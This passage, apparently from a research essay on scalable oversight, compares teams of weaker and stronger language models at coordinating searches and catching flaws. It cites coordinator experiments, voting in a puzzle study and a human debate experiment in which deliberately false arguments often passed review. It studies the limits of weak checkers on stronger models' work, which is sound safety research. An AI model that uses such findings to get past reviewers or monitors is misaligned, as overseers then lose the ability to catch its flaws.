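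Kim and colleagues have some evidence that combining findings can be easier than making them. They tested teams of strong and weak models that searched web documents for answers. With models from all three companies they tested, a weak coordinator with strong searchers did better than a strong coordinator with weak searchers. One team of Anthropic models scored 42% with a weak coordinator and 32% when every member was strong. Cloudflare had the opposite impression of security work, where weaker models found faults but failed to connect them. The difference may be that it is obvious how to use the right document once a searcher has found it, whereas someone can see three minor faults without realizing what they do together.

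But among 13 teams that mixed weak and strong models, those with a coordinator still scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than comparable teams of strong models. The mixed teams whose members debated as equals scored about two points higher than the all-strong ones, mostly because of their stronger members.

### Answering questions and catching flaws

In all these language-model tests, the workers knew from the task roughly what to look for, whereas a reviewer often knows only that something might be wrong. The pairs test and the script test suggest that this difference matters a lot. GPT-5 and its helpers did well when the question named the relevant property, but teams did badly when the workers had to guess which details would matter to someone else.

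Adding up also tolerates more errors than reviewing does. In debate theory's terms, a total is usually more stable than a verdict that every module is safe, which one mistake can overturn. So a team may beat a strong model at totals with an error rate that would be unacceptable in a checker.

Some of the teams caught errors in their own work. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, factual errors fell by an average of 23% when a coordinator or other agents checked the answers, and rose by about 5% when nobody did. In Meyerson and colleagues' puzzle experiment, voting removed every wrong move. But in both cases the checking took place within the team, mostly among copies of one model, and each wrong move in the puzzle was wrong regardless of the other moves. Voting would not have corrected a mistake in the strategy given to every copy.

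None of these language-model experiments used a group of weaker models to find flaws in a stronger model's work. The weak critics that helped a strong model improve its answers did review that model's work, but the strong model decided which criticisms to act on.

The closest test of catching flaws is still Ought's experiment with film reviews, which used people. Unlike in the security tests, the flaws were deliberate, because the experts who argued for false claims knew the claims were false. Depending on the scoring rule, a third or more of those claims could pass, even though the arguments had only about four steps and a second expert had read the same short review and chosen quotations against them.
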